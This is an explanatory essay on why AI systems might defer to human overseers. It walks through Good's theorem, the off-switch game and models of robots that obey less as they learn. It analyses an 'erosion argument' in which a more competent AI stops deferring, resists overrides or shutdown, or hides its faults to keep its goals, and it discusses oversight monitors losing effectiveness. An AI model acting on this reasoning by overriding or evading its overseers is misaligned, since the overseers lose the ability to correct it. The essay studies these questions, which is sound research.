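# Deference based on an AI's humility, and what happens to it when the AI outgrows its overseers

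## Why an AI might defer to people, and how competence threatens the reason

An AI defers to a person when it lets that person's judgment or instruction, rather than its own judgment, settle what it does or believes. The person it defers to is its overseer, an individual or organization entitled to correct it, redirect it or shut it down. The overseer may be the company that trained the AI, a customer who has set it a task, or a regulator.

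One reason an AI might defer to people is humility. It might accept correction because people know better than it does, or because it is unsure what they want and their instructions are a good guide. People defer to one another for the same reasons. But both reasons depend on how the AI compares with its overseers, so they weaken as the AI becomes more competent.

### Evidence, deference and corrigibility

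Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating its overseers. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford introduced the term to AI research. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2014) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though rational agents have incentives by default to resist. They have these incentives because an agent can usually achieve more of its goals by staying switched on and keeping those goals unchanged. The four researchers looked for a design that would shut down when someone pressed a button, would neither prevent the press nor try to cause it, and would pass the same behaviour on to any subsystem it built. No proposal they examined met all of these conditions.

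Some later definitions require more than this, and others less. *Human Control* (2023) describes corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes a broader sense, in which the AI also helps keep its users informed and in control. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, asks only for goals that allow changes requested through designated channels. The appeal of these definitions is much the same. As Nayebi (2026) puts it, designers do not have to specify all of human value if the system stays open to correction when it goes wrong.

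Discussions of deference often confuse three ways an AI can respond to a person. It can treat the person's view as evidence, adjusting its own estimate by as much as the view deserves and then deciding for itself. It can defer in the strict sense, letting the person's view settle the decision even if it still disagrees. OpenAI (2025) asks for something close to this in the October edition of its published rules for its models. Under those rules, a model should obey users and developers except where an instruction falls into specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. Or the AI can merely not resist an intervention. For example, it might think a shutdown order is foolish and say so, but do nothing to stay running.

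It also matters that an AI doesn't resist shutdown when it disagrees with its overseers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out that a shutdown button is there in case all other assurances fail, for example when the system is already ignoring its operators. A button that works only while the AI agrees with them is of little use then. (CIRL is a setting in which a machine learns a person's goals while working with them.)

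Deference does not have to come from humility. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define deference to include cases where the AI believes it understands better than people do what is right, or what they will later prefer. Their analogy is a doctor who is confident that her bed-ridden but alert patient should have an anesthetic to help him sleep. She expects him to say no, but the law still requires her to ask, and she may not slip the drug in with his other medicines. She does not think he knows more about anesthetics than she does, so further medical training would not remove her reason to ask.

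Critch and Krueger also saw a danger in too much deference. If an AI running a city's electrical grid deferred to a single person's decision to shut it down, many people could suffer or die.

### What asking is worth

The argument that people know better is about relative competence, meaning how reliably one party judges a given matter compared with the other. This varies by matter, so an AI may write better code than its user but know less about why the user's firm wants the program. The argument from what people want is about preference uncertainty. A utility function ranks outcomes by number, and an agent tries to maximize the function's expected value, meaning its probability-weighted average. An AI with preference uncertainty tries to maximize people's utility function but is unsure what that function is, so it assigns probabilities to several candidates.

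Suppose Ruth is booking dinner with her friend Paul and cares only that he enjoys it. She is choosing between a Thai restaurant and an Italian one. If Paul likes spicy food, the Thai place is worth 10 to him and the Italian 4. If he doesn't, the Thai place is worth 0 and the Italian 6. Suppose Ruth's prior, her belief before she learns anything more, is that there is a 60 per cent chance he likes spicy food. The Thai place then has an expected utility of 6, and the Italian 4.8 (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6). If she had to book now, she would choose the Thai place.

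She can also ask Paul whether he likes spice. Her belief after hearing the answer is called her posterior. If he always answers correctly, she gets 10 in the 60 per cent of cases where he likes spice and 6 in the rest, which averages 8.4. That is 2.4 more than she can expect without asking. This expected gain from learning something before deciding is called the value of information.

Now suppose Ruth knows Paul better and is 95 per cent sure about the Thai place. Booking it without asking is worth 9.5 and asking first is worth 9.8, so asking adds only 0.3. Once she is certain of his answer, asking adds nothing, because she would book the same table either way. If the call is any trouble, she should stop asking before she is certain. If the trouble takes away half a point, for example, asking stops being worthwhile when she is about 92 per cent sure.

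Paul's reliability matters too. Suppose he answers such questions carelessly, and only four answers in five match what he would enjoy. When Ruth is 60 per cent sure, doing as he says is worth 7.2 points on average, against 6 for following her own guess. When she is 95 per cent sure, doing as he says is worse, at 8.6 against 9.5. If he then tells her "nothing spicy", her confidence should drop from 95 to about 83 per cent, but she should still book the Thai place, using his answer as evidence without deferring to it. Because a wrong booking loses 6 points in either direction, following Paul beats following her own guess exactly when he is right more often than she is.

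The general result behind the example is Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, traces the idea back to two manuscript pages by Frank Ramsey from the 1920s. For an agent that maximises expected utility, deciding after a free observation is never worse in expectation than deciding before it. It is strictly better if there is any probability that the observation will change the decision. In symbols, with *a* for acts, *h* for states of the world, *e* for possible observations and *U* for utility:

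Σₑ maxₐ Σₕ Pr(h, e) U(a, h) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ Σₕ Pr(h, e) U(a, h)

The agent picks the best act for each observation on the left side, but must pick a single act for all of them on the right. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that may choose the best tax regime for each state separately. Such a government cannot do worse, by its own measure, than one that must impose a single regime on the whole country. The two sides are equal when the agent is already certain what it will observe, or when every observation would lead to the same act.

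The theorem holds only if the observation uses up no money, time or opportunities and does not disturb what it measures, and if the agent expects to learn and choose sensibly afterwards. Skyrms illustrates disturbance with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is. Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even when the observation is free, if the observer cannot tell exactly what evidence she has received, as with a glance at an unmarked clock face.

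The condition most likely to fail for an AI is that asking people has no downside. Norbert Wiener, whom Critch and Krueger quote, warned in 1960 that people and machines operate on different time scales and do not mesh easily. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that, safety concerns aside, users may prefer capable and reliable agents to get on with a task without much interaction. An AI could therefore have reason to stop asking people while it still had something to learn from them.

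If an AI is in Ruth's place and an overseer is in Paul's, the two appeals to humility work together. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can either let a person switch it off or prevent it. In this model, the robot's incentive to defer comes from its uncertainty about the person's preferences, combined with the assumption that the person is good at choosing according to those preferences.

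### The erosion argument

The argument that competence erodes these reasons has six premises. At least one of the cases named with each premise tests it.

1. An AI that defers out of humility does so because it expects a better result from the overseer's instruction than from its own choice. The off-switch game puts this expectation into a formula.
2. It can expect a better result only if the overseer judges the matter more reliably, or if the instruction reveals something about what people want. Philosophers' work on deferring to experts and peers tests this for belief, and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority tests it for action.
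3. As the AI becomes more competent, fewer matters remain on which the overseer judges more reliably. Models in which the AI sees things the human cannot bear on this premise, as do experiments in which weaker supervisors try to correct stronger systems.
4. As the AI learns about people, their instructions have less left to reveal. Models of a robot that obeys less as it learns test this, and so does the question whether any amount of evidence could single out people's true preferences.
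5. Once an instruction offers no expected gain, the AI will follow its own judgment wherever the two conflict. The problem of fully updated deference tests this premise in the case of an AI that has learned everything the available evidence can teach about human preferences.
6. The AI has no reason to defer apart from humility. Designs that build acceptance of correction into an AI's preferences would make this false, and so would a duty to defer because people cannot verify the AI's judgment or have the right to decide.

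So an AI that becomes competent enough will stop deferring. A LessWrong article on *updated deference* gives the core of this reasoning and adds that an AI that can foresee this may resist shutdown even before then.

This conclusion strictly applies only to deference. An AI could stop letting people settle its decisions and still treat their views as evidence, as Ruth did with Paul's. Corrigibility is more at risk, because an agent that expects its own choices to turn out better than the overseer's also expects every override to make the outcome worse. It therefore has an incentive to prevent overrides, unless something other than humility stops it.

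If an AI judges better than people do and is trying to give them what they want, they gain when it stops deferring. The example of the electrical grid supports this. But the AI's confidence may not be justified. An AI may have a misspecification, an error in its built-in model of people or their preferences that learning does not correct, and be just as confident as an AI without one. Current practice also relies on fixing faults after they appear. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay on AI training, describes the default plan as finding the situations in which a model behaves badly and training the bad behaviour away. An AI intent on keeping its existing goals would defeat that plan by hiding its faults.

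An AI's reasons for deferring matter less while it is weak, because its overseers can stop it whether or not it agrees. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers what could keep an AI corrigible once it was able to overcome its constraints. The AI might truly value accepting them, but getting it to do so is the alignment problem again. Its architecture might make escape impossible, but nobody has demonstrated such an architecture for systems at that level. An inability to escape would contradict the assumption that the AI can overcome its constraints. The paper leaves open the possibility that a capable AI would endorse corrigibility through its own reasoning, because human trust and legitimate institutions are worth preserving. That reason would be different from humility, and it would make premise 6 false.

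### The position in late 2026

Premise 3 is already partly true. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has studied more than thirty advanced systems, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that AI was becoming competitive with human experts, or better than them, in a growing number of domains. Developers are also using these systems to speed up AI research (AISI, *Technical primer*, 2026).

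Oversight has also changed, and now consists of auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards, according to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews. AISI found that existing techniques largely work on today's systems but depend on properties that may not last, such as reasoning in text that people can read. The monitor is now commonly a language model itself. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's pre-release tests of new models to track the properties that make monitoring possible. They reported in December that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

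Overseers can also become less competent relative to an AI because their own work gets worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects evidence that people who supervise AI take shortcuts, such as taking fluent prose or citations as signs of accuracy. Experienced developers overseeing coding agents treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. An overseer who works this way is less able to correct the AI, even if the AI's abilities haven't improved.

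## The off-switch game

An overseer who takes shortcuts gives an AI less reason to defer, and the off-switch game can be used to calculate how much less. A machine usually has an incentive to stay on because, as Stuart Russell, one of the game's four designers, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the game to find out when a machine would still have a reason to leave its off switch working.

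The game has two players, a human and a robot. They can stand for one person and one machine or, at the extreme, for humanity and all AI systems together. The robot is considering an action that is worth some amount U to the human. U is positive if the action would benefit her and negative if it would harm her. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once. This means bypassing the human, for example by disabling the off switch, and she gets U.
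- It can tell her what it proposes and wait. She gets U if she lets it go ahead and 0 if she switches it off.
- It can switch itself off, which gives her 0.

The robot's payoff is always the same as the human's. It has no separate interest in staying on, so it will bypass her only if it expects her to be better off that way. She knows U but cannot write her utility function down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U's possible values. The game leaves out cases in which the robot knows something about the world that she doesn't, or could learn her preferences without waiting for her decision.

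Waiting helps the robot only because the human's decision depends on U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would lead sometimes to U and sometimes to 0, whatever U was, and on average that cannot beat choosing the better of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with earlier work on corrigibility by Soares and colleagues, which could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

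### The incentive to defer

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and let E stand for the expected value given the robot's beliefs. The robot's incentive to defer, Δ (delta), is the value of waiting minus the value of the best thing the robot can do without her:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

Taking away the larger of two numbers leaves the smaller of the two differences, so the formula can also take this form:

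Δ = min{E[−U(1 − π(U))], E[Uπ(U)]}

The expression before the comma is the gain from waiting rather than acting at once. It equals the average harm the human prevents by pressing the switch, minus any benefit she blocks by mistake. The expression after the comma is the gain from waiting rather than switching off, which equals the average value of what she allows.

Now suppose she is perfectly rational, meaning that she allows the action whenever U is zero or more and otherwise presses the switch. Then she blocks only harmful actions and never allows one, and the formula becomes:

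Δ = min{E[−U | U < 0] Pr(U < 0), E[U | U > 0] Pr(U > 0)}

Neither expression can be negative, so with a perfectly rational human, the robot never does worse by waiting (Theorem 1 of the paper). If the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being harmful, both expressions are positive and waiting is strictly better than its other options. This holds even if the robot is very confident that the action is good. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem, since the human's decision is a free observation of whether U is positive.

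Russell illustrates the theorem with a hotel booking, an example that Neth retells in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice but doesn't know how much she would like it. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice says yes, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she says no and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, 8 more than booking at once.

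Suppose Rob then gets to know Alice better, and the range of values it considers possible narrows around the same average of 10.

| Possible values of the booking | Book at once | Ask Alice | Gain from asking | Asking pays if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 1.25 | 10% |
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | (never pays) |

The booking looks equally good in every row, but the gain from asking shrinks as Rob learns. With a range of −10 to 30, there is a 25 per cent chance that Alice would dislike the hotel, by 5 on average, so letting her veto it saves an average of 1.25. With a range of 0 to 20, Rob is still unsure how much she would like the hotel but is sure that she wouldn't dislike it, so letting her veto it gains nothing. A robot can therefore lose its incentive to ask while it is still quite uncertain about a person's preferences,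 as long as that uncertainty doesn't affect what it should do.

The last column of the table allows for Alice's mistakes. Suppose she gives the wrong answer at some fixed rate *e*, whether or not she would like the hotel. With the widest range, asking is worth 18(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, which is more than 10 only if *e* is below about 31 per cent. With a range of −10 to 30, the limit is 10 per cent. If Alice were wrong one time in five, she would be worth asking while Rob was new to the job, but not later.

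### Certainty, mistakes and the cost of asking

If the robot is certain that the action is worth a particular amount *u*, its incentive to defer is:

Δ = −|*u*| × (the probability that the human chooses wrongly)

To see why, suppose *u* is positive. The robot would act if left alone, so waiting makes a difference only when the human presses the switch by mistake and loses *u*. If *u* is negative, the robot would switch itself off, so waiting makes a difference only when she mistakenly lets it go ahead. (The formula printed in the paper reverses these two cases.) Waiting can therefore at best lose nothing. This gives the paper's Corollary 1, that waiting is optimal for a robot that is certain of *u* only if the human is perfectly rational.

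But if the robot is certain what the human wants, it is indifferent to waiting for her decision, even when she is perfectly rational. She would make the same choice the robot was going to make, so waiting is no better than acting or switching itself off, whichever is right. The robot might leave its off switch alone, but nothing in its goals gives it a reason to. Any chance that she makes a mistake then makes waiting worse than following its own judgment, and so does any drawback to asking, such as a moment's delay.

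A robot need not be certain for this to happen. Suppose a good action is worth 1, a bad one is worth −1, and the robot thinks there is a probability *q*, below one half, that its action is bad. Acting at once is worth:

(1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q*

The human misjudges the action with probability *e*, whether it is good or bad. If the robot waits, she allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth:

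(1 − *q*)(1 − *e*) − *qe* = 1 − *q* − *e*

The difference is *q* − *e*, so the robot defers exactly when *e* is less than *q*, that is, when the human makes fewer mistakes than the robot would make alone. The same rule determined whether Ruth should follow Paul's advice about dinner. If asking carries a penalty of *c*, the robot defers only when *e* + *c* is less than *q*.

If a human is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a robot that would be wrong 20 per cent of the time on its own gains 0.15 by deferring to her. Once the robot's error rate has fallen to 1 per cent, deferring loses 0.04. Her judgment has not changed, and the robot can still learn from her answer, but it will no longer let her answer decide what it does.

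Higher stakes can delay that point. If a bad action would do 100 times as much harm as a good one would do good, the robot keeps deferring to the same human until its chance of being wrong falls below about one in 1,900. This is somewhat reassuring, because even a fairly unreliable overseer is still worth consulting about a possible disaster, but it depends on the robot recognizing the danger. A robot that wrongly put the probability of disaster at one in a million would go ahead without asking.

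Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think an AI is sometimes right not to defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has little uncertainty about what it is supposed to do, and a toddler could hardly work out what was wrong if its driving were faulty. This argument depends on the child's limited reasoning, so it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

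Most people would agree that the toddler shouldn't have the switch. But the model has no special rule for children, and its result depends only on how well each party judges the matter at hand. If an AI's judgment on some matter were as far ahead of an adult's as the car's is ahead of the toddler's, the model would imply that the adult shouldn't have the switch either.

### Theorem 2: when mistakes depend on the stakes

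A fixed error rate is a crude picture of human judgment, since people are less likely to get a choice wrong when one option is obviously far better. To allow for this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a noisily rational human, who usually picks the better option and errs more often when little is at stake. Her probability of allowing an action is:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

β measures how prone she is to error. When β is close to zero she almost never errs, and when it is very large she errs about half the time. If β is 10, she wrongly blocks an action worth 20 about 12 per cent of the time and one worth 50 less than 1 per cent of the time.

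The theorem also assumes that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². It then gives the incentive to defer as the difference between two terms:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess, which means switching the robot off if μ is positive and letting it go ahead if μ is negative. The slope of π, written π′, is how much more likely she is to allow an action if it becomes slightly better.

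The proof uses a standard identity for normal distributions, E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]. The left side is the value of waiting. Subtracting the value of the robot's best guess, which is μ or 0, turns μE[π(U)] into −|μ| Pr(C) and leaves the σ² term unchanged.

The term |μ| Pr(C) is the average loss her overrides would cause if, like the lightning, they had nothing to do with U. It depends on how much better the robot expects its best guess to be than the alternative, and how often it expects her to override that guess. The term σ² E[π′(U)] is the robot's gain from her being more likely to stop a worse action than a better one. It depends on how uncertain the robot is and how closely her decisions follow U. If she tended to stop the better actions, this term would be negative and the robot would never defer to her.

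The two terms are easy to calculate under a slightly different model of human error. Suppose the human misjudges U by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10, and allows any action that looks worthwhile to her. The robot expects the action to be worth 10. If the standard deviation of the robot's belief is 30, the gain from waiting is 10.8 and the loss is 3.8, so it strongly prefers to wait. If its standard deviation is 10, the gain is 2.2 and the loss is 2.4, so it narrowly prefers to act. At 5, the gain is 0.6 and the loss is 1.9. In this example, the robot stops deferring roughly when it can estimate the action's value as precisely as she can.

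Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty beyond what the evidence supports makes the robot less useful, although the theorem might suggest adding uncertainty to keep it deferential.

### Other beliefs, other errors and a second robot

Bell-shaped beliefs are convenient for the proof but often unrealistic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) seeks the robot's best move whatever the shape of its beliefs. It replaces the error-prone human with one who chooses perfectly but who may, with some probability, be trying to bring about the worst outcome for herself. This substitution works because there are only two options, so every mistake amounts to picking the worse one. Chance determines whether the action is good or bad and whether the human is trying to pick the better or the worse option, so the robot faces one of four possible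 situations without knowing which.

The robot then needs five numbers to decide. They are the probability *p* that the action is good, its average benefit *G* if it is good, its average harm *L* if it is bad, and the probabilities that the human judges correctly in each case, written here as *r*₊ for good actions and *r*₋ for bad ones. Acting at once is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. Waiting is worth:

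*p* *r*₊ *G* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*₋)*L*

Comparing the two, the robot prefers acting to waiting when:

*p*(1 − *r*₊)*G* > (1 − *p*) *r*₋ *L*

The left side is the benefit she would lose by blocking good actions, and the right side is the harm she would prevent by blocking bad ones. (The condition printed in the paper contains an error, but this version follows from the last line of the paper's preceding proof.) When benefit and harm are the same size and she is equally reliable in both cases, the condition reduces to comparing *e* with *q*. The error limits in the hotel table also follow from it.

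The five numbers are enough only for some patterns of human error, although Wängberg and colleagues present them as enough for any. Their formula multiplies the average benefit by the average chance of a correct judgment, which is right only if that chance does not vary with the size of the benefit. A noisily rational human makes most of her mistakes when little depends on her judgment, so her mistakes do less harm than the formula implies and deferring to her is worth more. The result still holds if each judgment counts in proportion to how much depends on it.

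Adding a second robot can reverse the effect of human error. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) studied a game in which each of two robots could take one of two actions or ask a human to choose for it. The results were fairly simple when the robots were sure that each had a single best action whatever the other did. But when they were unsure whether their interests conflicted, under some conditions one robot became more inclined to ask as the human became less rational. The researchers call this counterintuitive. Comparing error rates is therefore not a reliable way to predict what a group of AI agents will do, even if it works for each agent alone.

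### A robot that learns from choices

In the games so far, the robot starts with a belief about U, with no account of where it came from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a stage in which the robot learns. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends the other a message. Here the message is a list of the human's past choices, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. The robot uses the list to estimate her utility function and how uncertain that estimate is. It then proposes a new recipe, and can adopt it at once, keep the old one or let her decide. She may misjudge recipes that are close in quality.

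Their results agree with the original ones. If the human never errs, letting her decide is never worse than the alternatives. If she sometimes errs and the robot has no uncertainty, letting her decide is never the best choice. Uncertainty is necessary for deference to a fallible human, but not sufficient, since she may still err too often for how uncertain the robot is. When communication carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a human who never errs. The researchers conclude that a human who wants to keep the off switch should not penalize her own messages to the robot.

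They also asked whether the human would do better to lie about her preferences. Honesty is normally best for her because the robot is trying to maximise her utility. But if her errors are random and she knows in advance how she will misjudge a particular proposal, she could have a reason to mislead the robot in a single round of the game.

Benavoli and colleagues tested the results in 1,000 simulations. In each one, the robot saw 30 error-prone choices and estimated the utility function behind them by four methods. Three methods kept track of uncertainty, and robots using them deferred in some simulations, with only small differences between the methods. The fourth kept only the most probable estimate, as a standard neural network would, and the robot using it never deferred.

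That robot had seen the same 30 choices as the others but could not represent how little it had learned about the human from them. So a lack of deference is not a sign of competence. A badly built robot can stop deferring for the same reason as a very well-informed one, and an overseer who sees only its behaviour may not be able to tell which it is.

A robot can also make the opposite mistake of seeing too much error in people. Developers often train language models on human judgments of which of two answers is better, and usually make the judges pick one. But a person may find two options incomparable, for instance because one is kinder and the other more honest. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon showed in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that someone who has to choose between such options may choose differently on different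 days, and that the robot will mistake the reversals for irrationality. It would then have less reason to defer to the person, even though the person had made no mistake. They propose letting people say that they cannot rank the options, and giving the robot a model of preferences that allows for this.

### Neth's objections

The philosopher Sven Neth has two objections to the idea that preference uncertainty will make an AI defer. One is that the AI may not value learning. Good's theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility, and developers might have reasons to build another kind of agent. For example, people often give extra weight to the worst that could happen, and might want an AI acting for them to do the same. Such an agent can turn down free information because it gives extra weight to the risk that it will be misled. Agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of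 exact ones can also turn down free information.

Even an agent that does maximise expected utility has to be certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly when it learns something. Neth doubts that an advanced AI would have this certainty. Conditionalization, the standard rule for revising beliefs, is NP-hard to carry out exactly, which means it is at least as hard as notoriously difficult problems such as the travelling salesperson problem. An AI is also a physical system that can malfunction, and a sufficiently advanced one would know this about itself. If it assigns any probability to revising its beliefs wrongly, there will be some situation in which it should refuse free information.

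This holds in some situation, not necessarily in every one. A slight doubt of this kind would hardly matter to Rob when asking Alice is worth 8, but it could matter a great deal when asking is worth almost nothing. As an AI grows more competent, its gain from asking shrinks towards zero, so even small departures from Good's assumptions may eventually stop it from asking.

Neth's other objection is that an AI that does value learning may not learn people's actual preferences. In his version of the hotel example, Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, so Rob is 90 per cent sure that she would like the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always accurate. But Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying to Rob or to herself. If there is more than about a 1.2 per cent chance that her answer is misleading, Rob does better to book without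 asking. However small that chance is, the same is true if Rob is confident enough that she would like the hotel.

Rob would still lose nothing by listening to Alice if it could then decide for itself, as Ruth could after hearing from Paul. If 2 per cent of answers are misleading, booking the hotel still has an expected value of about 2.8 after Alice says no, so Rob would book it anyway. Neth concludes that the connection between valuing information and deferring is weaker than Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest. The two coincide in Theorem 1 only because a perfectly rational human's answer is always worth following.

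Mathematically, a misleading answer is much the same as a mistaken decision, and the original paper had already shown that a robot may not defer to a human who makes mistakes. Neth adds an argument that this undermines the purpose of the game, which was to spare designers from having to write down the right utility function by having the robot let people correct it. Once answers can mislead, whether Rob defers depends on its prior about Alice's preferences, and Neth thinks the right prior is presumably just as hard to specify as the right utility function.

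One reply Neth considers is that an AI with good reason to distrust an answer should not follow it, as with the toddler. He accepts this for an AI with a reasonable prior, but an AI with a strange prior would reason the same way and could do something terrible. Another reply is to build the AI so that it never suspects people of giving misleading answers. That would handicap it in any task that requires understanding people, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, and a false model of human psychology can itself cause failures of deference.

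Failures might also be rare. Neth replies that one could be enough if the action was irreversible, and borrows Russell's example of an AI that carries out a plan to stop climate change and permanently turns the sky orange. He also sees no good reason to expect failures to be rare, since people so often misstate what they want. This last point would be stronger if he estimated how often an AI's confidence would exceed the reliability of the answers it gets. But he is arguing against a guarantee, so he only needs to show that failures are possible.

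Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply, but four years earlier he had made more modest claims for this kind of model in a podcast interview with Filan (2021). He described assistance games, the family of models that includes the off-switch game, as primarily a tool for analysis. He did not think that building the AI of the time as the solution to such a game would on its own meaningfully reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, because the available methods could not track uncertainty well enough in a system powerful enough to be dangerous.

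## The robot that obeys less as it learns

The robot in the off-switch game faces one decision and starts with fixed beliefs about what the human wants. An assistant that works for someone for months gets many instructions and can learn something about that person's preferences from each one. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this longer relationship to find out how a robot's obedience changes as it learns.

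In their model, a human supervises a robot through a series of tasks. At each step she orders an action, and the robot sees the order and then decides what to do. They share the same reward, which is a weighted sum of the action's features, such as its speed, price and risk:

reward = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

The human and the robot can both see the features, written φ (phi). Only the human knows the weights, written θ (theta), so the robot has to infer them from her orders. She is noisily rational, so some of her orders are mistakes. No task affects the next one, so the robot never has a reason to experiment now to do better later.

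A blindly obedient robot does whatever she orders. The alternative is a robot that uses inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring someone's preferences from their behaviour. This robot estimates the weights from all her orders so far, including the latest, and takes the action that is best by its estimate, whether or not she ordered it.

Milli and colleagues define a robot's obedience as the probability that it does what the human ordered. Its autonomy advantage is how much more reward it gets, on average, than it would by following the order. A robot that always obeys has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of 0, so a robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

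### Why obedience falls

Suppose Nora's self-driving car can take her to work by the motorway or by a back road. The same route suits her better every day. She knows which, but she is half asleep in the mornings and names the wrong route one time in five. The car starts with no idea which she prefers.

On the first morning she says "back road". The car is 80 per cent sure she prefers the back road, so it obeys. If she says the same on the second morning, it becomes 94 per cent sure. If she then says "motorway" on the third, its confidence drops back to 80 per cent and it still takes the back road. In general, it takes whichever route she has named more often, and does as she says when the two are tied. It takes the right route on about 90 per cent of third mornings and 94 per cent of fifth mornings, while a car that always obeyed would do so on 80 per cent. Eventually it takes the right route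 every day, and so disobeys her whenever she names the wrong one.

Milli and colleagues proved that this happens in general. The best possible robot acts on its average estimate of the weights, and it never expects to do worse than a blindly obedient one, because it can always follow the order (Theorem 1). If a robot's estimate converges on the true weights, its advantage over the obedient robot rises to its maximum, and its rate of obedience falls to the share of her orders that are optimal (Theorem 2).

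The best robot is blindly obedient only if the human is perfectly rational (Theorem 3). If she never makes a mistake, each order rules out any weights under which another action would have been better. Her latest order is then the best action under every set of weights the robot still considers possible, so the robot obeys. If she does make mistakes, the robot will eventually know her preferences well enough to catch them.

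Nora's car obeys her 80 per cent of the time, but that figure overstates its deference. Once the car knows her preference, her orders no longer affect its route. It does what she says on four days in five only because on those days she orders the route it would have taken anyway. This supports the fourth premise of the erosion argument, that people's instructions reveal less to an AI as it learns about them.

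Milli and colleagues also ran simulations with 10 possible actions, 10 features and a noise level (β) of 2, at which the human orders the best action roughly half the time. The robot's advantage rose towards its maximum as its obedience fell. When the human was more erratic, the robot's final advantage was larger because more of her orders were worth overriding, but the robot took longer to reach it because her orders were poorer evidence of what she wanted.

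The same thing happens with the car. Suppose Nora's colleague Sam also has one and names the wrong route two times in five. The table gives the increase in each car's chance of taking the right route, compared with always obeying.

| Morning | Nora (wrong 1 time in 5) | Sam (wrong 2 times in 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 9.6 points | 4.8 points |
| 5th | 14.2 points | 8.3 points |
| 17th | 19.7 points | 20.1 points |
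| Eventually | 20 points | 40 points |

Sam's car gains less than Nora's for the first two weeks, but it ends up disobeying him twice as often.

A person's error rate may also rise as the AI takes on larger tasks. In the LessWrong post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave argue that people find long, complicated plans much harder to judge than single actions. An AI that proposes longer plans would therefore have more reason to ignore an order to shut down. It could ask for approval one small step at a time, but a household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be practically useless.

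### The first order

How the robot estimates its owner's preferences matters most at the start, when it has little evidence. Suppose Nora's car leaves the factory 90 per cent sure that its owner will prefer the motorway. When she first says "back road", the car's confidence that she prefers the back road rises from 10 to only 31 per cent, so it disobeys her.

A robot can avoid this by using a maximum likelihood estimate, which ignores prior beliefs and picks the preferences that make Nora's orders most probable. Such a robot follows the first order as long as some set of weights would make that order the best action (Theorem 4). It also doesn't need to know how error-prone the human is (Theorem 5). For example, the route Nora names more often is more likely to be the right one whether she is wrong one time in five or one time in three.

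The theoretically best robot does need to know how often a person makes mistakes. If the factory had told the car to expect a mistake only one morning in twenty, her first order would have raised its confidence in the back road to 68 per cent, and it would have obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that the "optimal" method may not be the one to use, because it is more sensitive to errors in the robot's model of people.

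### Missing and superfluous features

All this assumes that the robot's model includes everything the human cares about. Suppose Nora is wide awake, but one morning in five she drops her son at a school near the motorway, and the car's model doesn't include school runs. The car receives the same orders as before, attributes the unusual ones to sleepiness and takes the back road on school mornings. It is just as confident, but its disobedience now harms her as much as it would have helped if those orders had been mistakes.

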